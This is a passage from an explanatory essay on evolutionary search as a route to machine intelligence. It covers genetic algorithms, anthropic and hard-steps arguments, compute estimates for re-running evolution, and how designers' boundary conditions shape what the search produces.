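# Evolutionary search as a route to machine intelligence, and the problem of checking what it produces

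## How evolutionary search works

Evolutionary search is a family of computer methods that imitate natural selection. A program keeps a population of candidates, which may be designs, strategies, pieces of software or neural networks. It measures how well each candidate does at some task, drops the worse ones, makes altered copies of the better ones and repeats the process, often for hundreds of rounds. Engineers use it when they can tell how good an answer is but don't know how to construct one. Eiben and Smith, in *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things*, cite a group that used it to design light-trapping structures for thin solar cells and achieved more than a threefold gain over a classical limit.

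Researchers have also long proposed evolutionary search as a way to build minds. Early AI researchers expected to write the rules of intelligent behaviour by hand. Mitchell (1996) reported in *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms* that many of their successors thought the rules were too complex for that, and hoped instead that intelligence would emerge from very simple rules applied repeatedly. Evolutionary search is one way to try this. Another is the artificial neural network, a web of simple units joined by adjustable connection weights, and researchers often combine the two.

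### Heredity, variation and unequal reproduction

Natural selection requires that offspring resemble their parents (heredity), but not perfectly (variation), and that some individuals leave more offspring than others because of their differences (differential reproduction). *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that evolution will occur wherever these conditions hold, whatever the material. The material can be DNA or strings of bits in a computer's memory. Copying the strings provides heredity, random changes to the copies provide variation, and a rule for choosing which strings to copy provides differential reproduction.

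Each condition is needed for a different reason. Without heredity, an improvement disappears along with the individual that had it. Without variation, the population can never contain anything better than its best founder. If every individual leaves the same number of offspring, changes accumulate at random, in no particular direction.

Eiben and Smith point out that evolutionary search tends to improve candidates only if similar candidates perform similarly well. It would be little help in finding the eight-digit combination of a safe, because a guess with seven digits right opens the door no further than a guess with none right. Selection has nothing to favour until a guess happens to match the whole combination. Biologists and computer scientists picture this with a fitness landscape, an idea the geneticist Sewall Wright introduced in 1931. Each possible candidate is a point on a map,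 its neighbours are the candidates that differ from it by one small change, and its height is how well it performs. Selection moves a population uphill. The safe's landscape is flat except for a single spike at the correct combination. Other landscapes have many hills, and a population can get stuck on a low one because every small step from the top leads down.

### A genetic algorithm, step by step

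The best-known kind of evolutionary search is the genetic algorithm, which represents each candidate as a string of symbols and creates new candidates by both mutating and recombining strings.

The designer of an evolutionary search first has to choose an encoding, a rule for turning a string into a candidate. *Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, 1995) gives the example of a robot that must find its way out of a maze in at most 100 moves. Two bits are enough to name one of four moves (forward, backward, left, right), so a string of 200 bits is a complete plan. A string can also encode a strategy for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each turn has four possible outcomes, so a player who remembers one turn needs a list of four replies. The political scientist Robert Axelrod evolved players who remembered three turns, which takes 64 replies. He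 added six symbols for an imaginary past, which the player needs at the start of the game. Seventy symbols with two options each make 2⁷⁰ possible strategies, roughly a billion trillion, far too many to try one by one.

The program then creates a starting population of candidates, usually random strings, though the designer may include some sensible guesses. It scores each candidate with a fitness test, an automatic measurement that determines which candidates leave offspring. For the maze, the program has the robot follow each plan and counts how many steps from the exit it ends up.

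The program then selects parents, and there are several common ways to do this. In proportional selection, a candidate's chance of becoming a parent is its score divided by the total of all the scores. In tournament selection, the program picks a few candidates at random and the best of them becomes a parent. Truncation selection, the crudest method, uses the top fraction of candidates as parents and discards the rest.

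The next step is crossover, in which the program cuts both parents' strings at the same random point and swaps the tails to produce two offspring. Some variants cut at two points or draw each symbol from either parent at random. Each symbol in the offspring then has a small chance of mutating, typically around one in a thousand for bits. The offspring replace some or all of the old population, and the cycle repeats for a fixed number of generations or until a candidate reaches a score that the designer has set as good enough. Mitchell gives 50 to 500 generations or more as typical. Nearly every step involves chance, so two runs of the same program give different results, and researchers usually report averages over many runs.

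### One generation by hand

Mitchell works through a generation of four eight-bit candidates, each scored by its number of ones. The best string is obviously all ones, so it is easy to see what each step contributes. The table shows her starting population. Its last three columns give each candidate's chance of being picked as a parent in a single draw under proportional selection, a tournament between two different candidates, and truncation to the best half.

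| Candidate | String | Score | Proportional | Tournament of two | Best half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 00000110 | 2 | 2/12 (17%) | 1/6 (17%) | 0 |
| B | 11101110 | 6 | 6/12 (50%) | 3/6 (50%) | 1/2 (50%) |
| C | 00100000 | 1 | 1/12 (8%) | 0 | 0 |
| D | 00110100 | 3 | 3/12 (25%) | 2/6 (33%) | 1/2 (50%) |

B does equally well under all three methods, but the other strings' chances vary. C, the worst string, has a small chance on the roulette wheel and none under the other two methods. The wheel is also the only method that depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. Adding 100 to every score would bring all four chances to between 24 and 26 per cent, so the wheel would barely favour the better strings, while the tournament and truncation results would not change.

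Mitchell spins the roulette wheel four times, which picks B and D as the first pair of parents and B and C as the second. A is never picked, although it scores higher than C. A had a 48 per cent chance of missing out on all four spins.

Each pair has a 0.7 probability of crossing over. B and D cross over after the first bit, so the first offspring gets B's leading 1 and D's last seven bits, and the second gets D's leading 0 and B's last seven. B and C do not cross over, so the program copies them unchanged. Mutation then flips the sixth bit of the first offspring and the first bit of the copy of B.

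| Parents | Before mutation | After mutation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and D | 10110100 | 10110000 | 3 |
| B and D | 01101110 | 01101110 | 5 |
| B and C | 11101110 | 01101110 | 5 |
| B and C | 00100000 | 00100000 | 1 |

The average score has risen from 3 to 3.5, even though the best string, with its score of 6, has gone. (Many versions of the algorithm copy the best candidate across untouched to prevent this, a practice called elitism.)

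In this generation, the gain came entirely from selection. The four parents that the wheel picked have scores of 6, 3, 6 and 1, an average of 4, which is one point higher than the average before selection. Crossover left the average unchanged, because swapping tails moves ones between strings without changing their total number. The two mutations each turned a one into a zero, and together they lowered the average by half a point.

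The search needs mutation, as the starting population shows. All four strings end in 0. Selection can only copy that 0, and crossover can only move it between strings, so without mutation no descendant will ever reach 11111111. Mutation does harm on average, but only mutation can introduce the missing 1. It is also slow. At Mitchell's rate of one in a thousand per bit, it would take about 250 generations for a mutation to hit the last position in any of the four strings. (Two mutations in a single generation of 32 bits, as in her example, would occur about once in two thousand generations; presumably she included them to illustrate the step.) This is one reason why real populations are larger, between 50 and 1,000 strings in her account. Among a hundred random strings, some will almost certainly have a 1 in any given position, and crossover can then combine pieces from different strings in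 one string.

The selection step used only the four numbers 2, 6, 1 and 3. It would have run identically if the strings had stood for robot plans or aircraft wings. Eiben and Smith note that only the translation from string to candidate and the fitness test depend on the problem, and that the other parts are ready-made. Toffoli (2000) likewise observes in *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms* that the program runs properly without any information about what the strings mean, since all the interpretation happens in the fitness test.

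### Breeding and survival

A genetic algorithm with a fitness test resembles a stud farm more than a jungle. Lehman and colleagues compare it to the breeding of horses, where the breeder decides which animals mate and so selection follows human goals. A researcher who wants a robot to walk might score each controller by how far the robot gets before it falls, and breed from those that got furthest. (Whether distance is a good stand-in for walking is another matter, and scores can mislead badly.)

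Nature has no such test. Organisms reproduce or fail to, and "fitness" describes how well they did. Some computer systems work this way too. The ecologist Thomas Ray built one of them, Tierra, in the early 1990s. Its candidates are small programs that copy themselves inside a shared memory, competing for processor time and for space to hold their copies. Programs that get copied more than their rivals become more common, and they have no other standard to meet. According to Toffoli, forms of parasitism, symbiosis and collaboration arose from scratch in Tierra and its descendants. Avida, a later, similar system, lets experimenters grant extra processor time to programs that perform chosen computations, so it falls between natural selection and selection by an explicit test.

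The difference matters for anyone who wants something specific from the process. Toffoli points out that evolution never required the cheetah to be fast, even though how fast it runs makes evolution look like a programme for producing speed. Stealth or a different metabolism would have served as well if it had led to more surviving cheetahs. A breeder who insists on speed closes off those other routes and may get no beautiful animal at all, while one who insists on nothing has no control over the result. Enthusiasts for evolution as an engineering tool tend to skip over this trade-off when they point to the marvels of the living world.

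### Methods that follow a slope or a reward

Programmers train nearly all of today's neural networks by another method, gradient descent. Write θ for the network's weights and L(θ) for its error on a set of examples. Calculus gives the slope of the error with respect to each weight, written ∇L(θ), and the program moves every weight a small step downhill:

θ ← θ − α∇L(θ)

where α sets the size of the step. This only works if the error changes smoothly as the weights change. In Mitchell's example it doesn't, because a bit is 0 or 1 and there is nothing in between on which to measure a slope. The same goes for the text of a computer program, in which one altered character may make no difference or may stop the whole thing from running. Evolutionary search needs no slope. It tries the altered candidate and looks at the score.

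Where a slope does exist, though, searching without it takes more computation. One calculation of the slope shows which way to adjust every weight, while a score only rates the candidate as a whole. *The Basics*, a chapter of the 2025 textbook *Neuroevolution* by Risi, Tang, Ha and Miikkulainen, covers CMA-ES, a popular method that adapts the direction and spread of its mutations as it runs. The chapter recommends it for problems with fewer than about a thousand adjustable numbers, or around ten thousand if users can wait longer, whereas large neural networks have billions.

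Reinforcement learning is more closely related to evolutionary search. A single learner acts, receives rewards, and adjusts itself so that the actions that led to reward become more likely. It is hard to work out which actions those were, especially when the reward comes late. *The Basics* compares this to getting a smaller year-end bonus than expected, with no explanation. Evolutionary search avoids the problem by giving each candidate a single score for a whole lifetime of behaviour. Any learning takes place in the population, as some candidates leave copies and others don't.

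In *Evolving Solutions that are Competitive with Humans*, David Fogel describes how much evolutionary search can achieve with little information. He and Kumar Chellapilla evolved neural networks to judge positions in checkers. Each network played a series of games and received only its total points, not the results of individual games. After 100 generations, the best networks could compete with middling ("Class B") human players on the internet. After 840 generations, and with the inputs changed so that the networks could take account of the board's two dimensions, the best network finished in the top 500 of more than 120,000 players on a gaming site. The experimenters contributed some human insight by changing the inputs, but they supplied no expertise about how to play.

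The borders between these methods are less firm than their names suggest. In what researchers call natural evolution strategies, the program draws N candidates z₁, …, z_N at random around a centre μ, with spread σ, and gives each a score F(zᵢ). It then estimates an uphill direction for the centre:

(1/N) Σ F(zᵢ)(zᵢ − μ)/σ²

The centre moves towards each candidate in proportion to that candidate's score. This is evolutionary search because it varies a population and needs only scores from the fitness test. It is also gradient ascent on the population's average score, and the underlying formula comes from a 1992 paper on reinforcement learning by Ronald Williams. In 2017 a group of reinforcement-learning researchers reported that an evolution strategy had several advantages over their usual methods, including that it was easy to spread over thousands of machines and that repeated runs found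 more varied solutions.

### Where the idea came from

The proposal is about as old as the computer. In *Intelligent machinery*, a report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory published only after his death, Turing (1948) suggested that intellectual activity consists mainly of various kinds of search. He listed an evolutionary kind in which "a combination of genes is looked for, the criterion being survival value".

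Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, estimated that sixty programmers working steadily for fifty years might write a program able to hold a conversation. He proposed a quicker method, which was to build a machine that resembled a child's mind and then educate it. The experimenter could not expect to find a good child machine at the first attempt, and so would have to build one, see how well it learned, change it and compare the results. In Turing's comparison with evolution, the structure of the child machine corresponds to the hereditary material, changes in it correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment takes the place of natural selection.

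Turing hoped that this would be faster than natural evolution, because an experimenter who could trace a weakness to its cause could choose a mutation likely to fix it instead of relying on random ones. That requires the experimenter to understand some of what is happening inside the machine, and a few pages later Turing warned that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant" of this. He also argued that if rewards and punishments are the only means of communication, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments, so he wanted other channels as well. Most evolutionary search since then has relied on the score alone.

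Researchers in several places independently built working versions in the 1960s. In the United States, Lawrence Fogel, Alvin Owens and Michael Walsh evolved finite-state machines, which are devices that move between a fixed set of internal states according to what they read. They used mutation and selection without crossover, and published the work in 1966 as *Artificial Intelligence Through Simulated Evolution*. According to Fogel, their program matched or slightly beat graduate students at predicting the next symbol in a sequence. In Germany, Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed evolution strategies for engineering problems such as the shape of an airfoil. Rechenberg began with a population of one parent and one mutated offspring. Schwefel evolved a nozzle that outperformed the existing human design.

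John Holland, at the University of Michigan, wanted instead to study adaptation as it occurs in nature and to find ways of bringing it into computers. His genetic algorithm, set out in the 1975 book *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems*, introduced crossover within a large population, and he was the first to attempt a firm theory of why such a search should work. John Koza's *Genetic Programming* (1992) extended the approach to candidates that are themselves computer programs. By then the separate schools were merging, and people now use "genetic algorithm" for many methods that differ greatly from Holland's.

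### What the method does and does not require

Evolutionary search doesn't require an understanding of the candidates. For thousands of years, people bred better crops and more useful animals without knowing how traits pass from parent to offspring. An encyclopedia entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on the safety of advanced AI, suggests that with enough computing power, a sufficiently complex evolutionary algorithm could produce a superintelligence, even if its makers lacked the understanding of intelligence needed to design one directly.

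Toffoli doubted that evolutionary search reduces the need for understanding as much as it seems to. He gave the example of a fitness test meant to evolve a camera out of assorted materials. In theory the test only has to check whether the finished object takes pictures. In practice almost nothing in the early population will take a picture, so the test must reward half-built cameras in a workable order, without rewarding objects that look like cameras but don't function. Anyone who can write such a test already knows a great deal about how to make a camera.

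Toffoli's argument is strongest for a complicated object that has to meet a fixed specification. It is weaker where partial success is easy to measure, as with points in checkers, and it's not obvious which case a mind resembles. Evolutionary search requires a way to score candidates but no understanding of them. For intelligence, the open questions are whether selection can produce it at all and what designers can justifiably believe about a high-scoring candidate that none of them understands.

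## Does natural evolution show that selection can build a mind?

Natural selection works without foresight, and it produced human beings. Many people have concluded that a similar process could produce a mind in a computer, or that engineers, who do have foresight, could build one sooner. Hans Moravec, a roboticist then at Stanford, made an early and confident version of this argument in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976). He thought that evolution and engineering work in essentially the same way, by trying many possibilities and combining the successes. He inferred that if evolution has made something, designing an equally good one can't be impossibly difficult. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavy things could fly long before anyone built an aeroplane. He thought that artificial intelligence lacked power, as aviation once had. He estimated that computers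 were about a million times too slow and that the gap could close in ten years.

Others doubted that speed was the problem. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a response to a related paper, says there was no guarantee that the ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence, even with a billion times more processing power. The document is among the computer files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy.

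The philosopher David Chalmers later reduced the argument to two premises. The first is that evolution produced human intelligence, mechanically and without miracles. The second is that if evolution can do that, we can probably produce human-level artificial intelligence before long. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, took "before long" to mean within centuries, and he thought the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms.

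Almost nobody disputes that human intelligence evolved, so the weight falls on the "if". Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separate two arguments that people tend to run together. They call one the argument from problem difficulty:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then human intelligence is not extremely hard for evolutionary processes to produce.
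3. If it is not extremely hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

The other, the argument from evolutionary algorithms, keeps premises 1 and 2 and adds the claim that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, as much selection as it took to produce us. Only this version is about evolutionary search as a method. The conclusion of the argument from problem difficulty would also hold if someone designed the mind by hand.

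Premise 3 has some independent support. Shulman's talk *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* lists fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as things that are hard for evolution but fairly easy for modern people, because people can plan and use theory. On this view, evolution's success at solving a problem sets an upper limit on how difficult that problem can be. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that confidence in engineers has to come from somewhere other than evolution. Anyone with enough of that confidence doesn't need the evolutionary argument, since they would expect engineers to solve even the problems that evolution can't.

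### Every observer finds that intelligence evolved

Premise 2 is the most vulnerable part of the argument, though it looks like common sense. Shulman compares intelligence with sonar. Sonar evolved on Earth, so it probably isn't extremely hard to evolve. If it were, we would not expect to find any. The same reasoning fails for intelligence, because creatures that can ask the question will always find that intelligence evolved on their planet, however rarely that happens elsewhere. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

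Shulman and Bostrom describe two extreme possibilities. In one, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life develop human-level intelligence. In the other, human-level intelligence takes so much luck that it evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. In either case, every civilisation would find that evolution had produced its ancestors.

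How much this weakens premise 2 depends on what people should infer from the fact that they exist, which is an unsettled question about probability. Suppose God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms 1 to 10; if tails, a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. A woman who knows all this discovers she is in one of the first ten rooms. How likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads?

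Under the self-sampling assumption, she should reason as if she were a random draw from all the observers in some reference class, such as everyone God created. All of them are in the first ten rooms after heads, but only one in a hundred is after tails, so she should think heads 100 times as likely as tails. Under the self-indication assumption, her existence is also evidence for whichever outcome creates more people. Before she learns her room number, she should therefore think tails 100 times as likely as heads. Her room number then favours heads by the same factor, which leaves her at even odds.

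The same reasoning applies with planets in place of rooms. If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, every member lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, so under the self-sampling assumption our existence can't help us tell the two universes apart. The assumption still allows inferences from other evolved traits, such as sonar. Someone who thinks it equally likely that 1 per cent of planets like ours have sonar and that all of them do should, on finding it here, consider the second possibility a hundred times as likely as the first.

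The self-indication assumption is almost enough on its own to support premise 2. The universe where intelligence evolves easily contains about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with observers like us, so our existence favours it by that factor. Shulman and Bostrom note that even if the rest of the evidence made the universe where intelligence is very hard to evolve a trillion trillion times more probable, someone who accepts the assumption should still be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard to evolve. They add the small qualification that our late arrival in Earth's history and the lack of visible aliens suggest intelligence may not be as common as it could be.

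It seems strange that this rule settles a question about brains without examining any. The rule also has the notorious consequence that someone who gives any probability above zero to a world with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that they live in one. Those who find this unacceptable have to look in the biological record for evidence that remains informative despite the selection effect.

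### Crows and octopuses

The selection effect guarantees that observers will find intelligence among their own ancestors, but not anywhere else. Convergent evolution, in which a trait evolves independently in separate lineages, is therefore good evidence.

*Fighting Human Hubris* quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who writes that "evolution built minds twice over". The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless have large nervous systems and memory, and they use tools. Moravec describes a film in which an octopus finds a lobster in a corked fishbowl. It probes the bowl repeatedly, returning to its lair between attempts, and finally wraps a tentacle round the cork and pulls.

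The ancestors of crows and ravens separated from ours about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Moravec adds that birds do their advanced learning with forebrain regions that mammals lack, and that the cortex, which mammals rely on, is small and relatively unimportant in birds. The two groups therefore more likely evolved advanced learning separately than inherited it from a common ancestor.

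These animals rule out one way in which intelligence could have been hard to evolve. If the path from a worm's nervous system to complex learning and tool use had required absurd luck, it should not have happened several times on one planet. But Shulman and Bostrom give several reasons for caution:

- A crow's brain may work in a way that evolution cannot extend to human level. Chess programs beat people at chess, and their methods don't carry over to much else.
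- All these animals inherited neurons from a common ancestor. If the neuron was the lucky break, or some obscure feature of that worm made later brains possible, every clever descendant benefited from the same luck. Eyes are a precedent. They evolved in many lineages, but all of them use proteins and regulatory genes that the common ancestor already had.
- No animal outside the human line has reached human level, so the hard part could lie between crows and us.

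A shared neuron is a smaller problem for engineers than the gap between crows and people, because computer models of single neurons already predict their behaviour fairly well. The gap could mean that evolving from crow-level to human-level intelligence is very hard, or that the first species to get there takes over the niche and prevents a second from following. Humans have driven many species to extinction, and no other human species survives. It's difficult to tell these explanations apart with only one example.

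### Hard steps

The timing of evolution is also evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligence took about as long to appear on Earth as the Sun's expected lifetime, within a factor of two or so. He saw no reason for the two to be related, since evolution could typically take a million years to produce observers, or a trillion. If it were very fast, we should find ourselves on a young planet. Observers would hardly ever appear if it were very slow, but any who did would have to appear before their star ran out, and probably towards the end. Carter concluded that our evolution included at least one "hard step", a necessary event whose average waiting time is longer than the planet has available.

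If n hard steps must happen in sequence, the chance that all of them have happened by time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. Among the few planets that complete them within a habitable period T, the chance of having finished by time t is therefore (t/T)ⁿ. The steps also tend to be evenly spaced, with an average gap of T/(n + 1) between one step and the next, and between the last step and the end of the period.

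Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may have a little over a billion habitable years left, so humans arrived about four-fifths of the way through. With seven hard steps, the chance of arriving that early or earlier is 0.8⁷, or 21 per cent, matching a calculation by the economist Robin Hanson. With twenty steps it is about 1 per cent, and with a hundred it is about two in ten billion. Shulman and Bostrom speak of fewer than eight hard steps, but a one-in-five chance is only weak evidence for that limit. If the model is right, the evidence against dozens of steps is far stronger.

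But the timing is very weak evidence of how hard each step was. Hanson gives the example of a burglar who has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error. If we count only the burglars who succeed, a lock that normally takes a million years will seem to have taken about as long as one that normally takes an hour, because anyone it delayed for longer ran out of time and isn't counted. A single hard step could still be unlikely enough to make intelligence extremely rare.

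The timing also leaves open whether there were any hard steps at all. In *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) dispute Carter's assumption that nothing in particular would have delayed our arrival. Earth's surface was not always fit for animals, and early on it may have been unfit for complex cells too. If geology and earlier life took billions of years to create suitable conditions, intelligence could appear late even if each biological step happened fairly easily once conditions allowed.

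They consider five popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex (eukaryotic) cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. Each apparently happened only once, which is the main reason for thinking it improbable. But other lineages may have made the same breakthrough and died out without trace. For example, an amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired its own photosynthetic bodies from bacteria roughly 100 million years ago, long after the ancestors of plants and algae did something similar. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly have missed this second origin. The first lineage to succeed can also prevent others from doing so, by occupying the niche or changing the environment. Photosynthesis, for instance, added oxygen to the air, which destroyed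 the conditions in which life began.

Mills and colleagues offer an alternative to the hard-steps model that explains our late arrival without assuming that we were improbable. This considerably weakens the inference that a step was hard because it happened late or only once. They do not claim to have refuted the model, and they concede that their five candidate steps are spaced fairly evenly through Earth's history, as the model predicts.

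Andrew Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, keeps Carter's model but adds long delays caused by the planet itself. If hard steps cannot occur during a total of Δ years, the average time of the last of n hard steps becomes (nT + Δ)/(n + 1). Our arrival at 80 per cent of T fits four hard steps if there were no delays, and two or three if the delays totalled 1.5 billion years. Watson's preferred candidates are photosynthesis and complex cells, followed by the emergence of humans.

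If there are no hard steps, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on planets where life has had long enough to develop, whereas Watson expects astronomers to find almost none. Finding oxygen alone would not prove there was life, since some lifeless processes also produce it. Traces of methane alongside the oxygen would be better evidence.

Most of this dispute doesn't matter for machine intelligence, because engineers already have computers and electricity and don't need photosynthesis or complex cells to evolve. The only relevant steps are those that concern brains, chiefly the origin of the neuron and of whatever separates humans from other clever animals. Finding an oxygen-rich planet would not settle whether the Last of these was a hard step. Watson counts it as one because he sees no reason why a technological species could not have arisen at any time in the past 500 million years.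 Mills and colleagues reply that nearly every ingredient of human intelligence exists in some other animal, and that our relatives may have been on the same path until we displaced them.

### What it would cost to run evolution again

Even if premise 2 is true, the argument from evolutionary algorithms still requires enough computing power to repeat the process. Shulman and Bostrom estimate the computation needed to simulate every nervous system that has ever existed. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. Giving each one a fruit fly's 100,000 neurons, which is generous, makes 10²⁴ neurons, and they multiply by ten to cover all other animals. Simulating one neuron for one second takes from about one arithmetic operation in very abstract models to about 10¹⁰ in detailed ones. Finally, they assume that the simulation covers a billion years of evolution in one year.

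They estimate 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second, though the low end appears to be a slip, because the inputs they list give 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote reached 10¹⁶. At the rate of progress they assumed, a tenfold gain every 6.7 years, another century would bring machines to about 10³¹.

A later estimate, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra's "evolution anchor", plays a large part in forecasts of AI. As the research institute Epoch AI explains, it equates the computation needed to train a transformative AI system with all the computation that nervous systems have performed since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor had about the brainpower of a nematode worm and that around 10²¹ ancestors were alive at once. Together they would have performed 10²⁵ operations per second, or 10⁴¹ over 10¹⁶ seconds.

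The largest published estimate for training a single AI model in 2025 was about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, for xAI's language model Grok 4. The table converts each estimate to a total number of operations and divides it by the Grok 4 figure. The last three rows come from criticisms of Cotra's estimate that *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* collects.

| Estimate | Total operations | Multiple of Grok 4 |
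|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, low end as printed | 3 × 10³⁸ | 6 × 10¹¹ |
| The same, recalculated from their inputs | 3 × 10⁴¹ | 6 × 10¹⁴ |
| Shulman and Bostrom, high end | 3 × 10⁵¹ | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| Cotra's evolution anchor | 10⁴¹ | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Simulating the Earth as well, by a thermodynamic method | 10⁴⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Cotra's figure with the largest allowance for observation selection | 10⁴⁷ | 2 × 10²⁰ |
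| Simulating the Earth molecule by molecule | 10⁶⁰ | 2 × 10³³ |

Cotra's figure is 200 trillion times the Grok 4 estimate. Newer models have probably used more computation, but a run a hundred times larger than Grok 4's would still fall short by a factor of two trillion. Her figure is also close to the recalculated low end of the older estimate, but this agreement is less reassuring than it seems. Both estimates assume that neurons take very little computation to simulate, and both leave out the computation needed to simulate a realistic environment, which natural evolution already had.

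Engineers could be less wasteful than nature. Much of natural selection acted on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as immune systems. Intelligence often didn't help animals survive and reproduce, because big brains use energy and take time to mature, and learning is of little use to an animal that will soon be eaten. A designer could select directly for problem-solving, set tests of gradually increasing difficulty and avoid mutations that are always fatal. The environment could be abstract, like the symbolic worlds in which theorem-proving programs work. Shulman and Bostrom admit that they can't say whether all this would reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

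Starting from Cotra's figure, a saving of 10 orders of magnitude would leave a run about 20,000 times the size of Grok 4's, while a saving of 25 would leave 10¹⁶ operations, which one modern graphics card can do in minutes. If savings of that size were easy to find, someone would probably have evolved a mind by now. Except for the row that allows for selection effects, all of these figures also rest on the assumption that simulating one Earth is enough. If evolving intelligence takes luck, the search would also have to simulate planets where it doesn't evolve.

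### The case against evolving software

In 2018 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy looked for software that had evolved from scratch, without human help, and would have taken an experienced programmer at least an hour to write. He found none. One project, which its makers advertised as automatic programming, needed 5,700 generations to evolve a program that printed "hi", and about six million for one that printed "I love all humans". Other researchers had noticed that evolved programs never contained more than two nested loops. Yampolskiy thought the field's celebrated successes had all optimised something that people had already set up.

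He also argued that if computers could reproduce evolution's creativity, researchers would leave their programs running indefinitely, because new and more complex things would keep appearing. They don't, because the results level off, a problem that research on open-ended search tries to solve. He considered several explanations, including badly chosen fitness tests, and settled on the amount of computation required. He thought most progress had come simply from using bigger machines to search more of the possibilities, much as one would expect from random guessing.

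If re-running evolution takes anything like Cotra's figure of 10⁴¹ operations, we should expect these failures even if the evolutionary argument is correct. Yampolskiy cites an "extraordinarily long" run by John Koza's group that lasted 28.8 days on a thousand-node machine and produced two patentable inventions. If each node managed a billion operations per second, the run used about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ operations. That is less than Cotra's figure by a factor of more than 10²², so an experiment of this size can't show that a full re-run would fail.

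How well selection works also depends on what is being evolved. A small change to a program's text usually breaks the program, while a small change to a neural network's connections usually alters its behaviour only slightly, so selection can build on small improvements. Fogel and Chellapilla evolved neural networks that played checkers. These networks would not have satisfied Yampolskiy, because their designers had fixed the structure and the game in advance, but they do show that his evidence about code doesn't automatically apply to brains.

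Still, blaming failures on a shortage of computing power makes the argument from evolutionary algorithms untestable, since almost any failure could be excused in the same way. Yampolskiy's survey is good evidence that evolving complex software from scratch was impractical with the methods and machines of his time. It doesn't show what selection could do with much better methods and vastly more computing power.

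### What language models add

Language models now write software that would easily pass Yampolskiy's one-hour test. Developers train them mainly by gradient descent, first to predict human writing and then to do particular tasks. This supports the argument from problem difficulty, because engineers have obtained a wide range of abilities without repeating evolution, using roughly a 200-trillionth of the computation in Cotra's evolution anchor. The evidence is also free of the selection effect, because we would have been here to notice even if the models had failed.

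The success of language models lends much less support to evolutionary search. Their training text provides an enormous amount of guidance for gradient descent. People wrote that text using brains that had already evolved and knowledge that their cultures had collected over thousands of years. Early animals had nothing like it to learn from. The models' success also doesn't show how hard it was for human brains to evolve. Even if ours were the only planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ where such brains evolved, the books would still exist, and a network could still learn from them. An evolutionary search that starts with random strings and a score has no such guidance unless its designers supply it.

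## Boundary conditions: what the designers fix in advance

Designers have to make several decisions before selection can start, and these guide an evolutionary search even when the designers don't mean them to. They choose how a string becomes a candidate, which candidates the search begins with, what world the candidates act in, how much time and material they have, and how their behaviour reaches the fitness test. These decisions are the boundary conditions of the search. They limit what selection can produce, but often allow more than the designers realise.

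### What each condition allows

The encoding determines which candidates can exist at all. The 200-bit string for the maze robot is a fixed list of moves, so no amount of selection will produce a robot that looks where it is going. An encoding also makes some candidates much easier to find than others. Lehman and colleagues describe small robots, built by Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici, that had to drive towards a light. Selection adjusted the connections between two light sensors and two wheels. The experimenters wanted to know whether they would get a well-known design in which each sensor drives the opposite wheel and the robot steers gently towards the light. Some of the robots looped their way there in a spin instead. Both designs were possible, but the well-known one needs finely balanced connections, while a very large share of the possible settings produces spinning. (The spinners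 also coped better with high motor speeds and with differences between robots, so they were arguably the better design.)

The starting population matters because selection and crossover can only use what the founders contain. All four of Mitchell's strings ended in 0, so selection and crossover alone could not produce one ending in 1. Designers can also start with something that partly works, as Daniel Hillis did when he gave his founders the opening steps of the best known sorting networks. This saves time but tends to keep the search close to existing designs.

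The rules of the environment determine what each behaviour leads to. No creature can learn to walk on a frictionless simulated floor, and eyes are useless in a world without light.

Resources include the number of candidates, the number of generations and the parts from which a candidate can be built. Designers sometimes withhold a resource to rule out a behavior, but this can fail. In another case from Lehman and colleagues, an evolutionary algorithm had found many ways for a robot arm to move a small box around a table. The researchers then disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, expecting the arm to push the box clumsily. But some evolved controllers swept the arm into the box at an angle that forced the gripper's fingers apart, and the gripper then held the box firmly.

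The last condition is what the test measures, for how long and with what equipment. The maze test records only the robot's final position, so a robot that reaches the exit and then moves away gets no credit for reaching it.

### No free lunch

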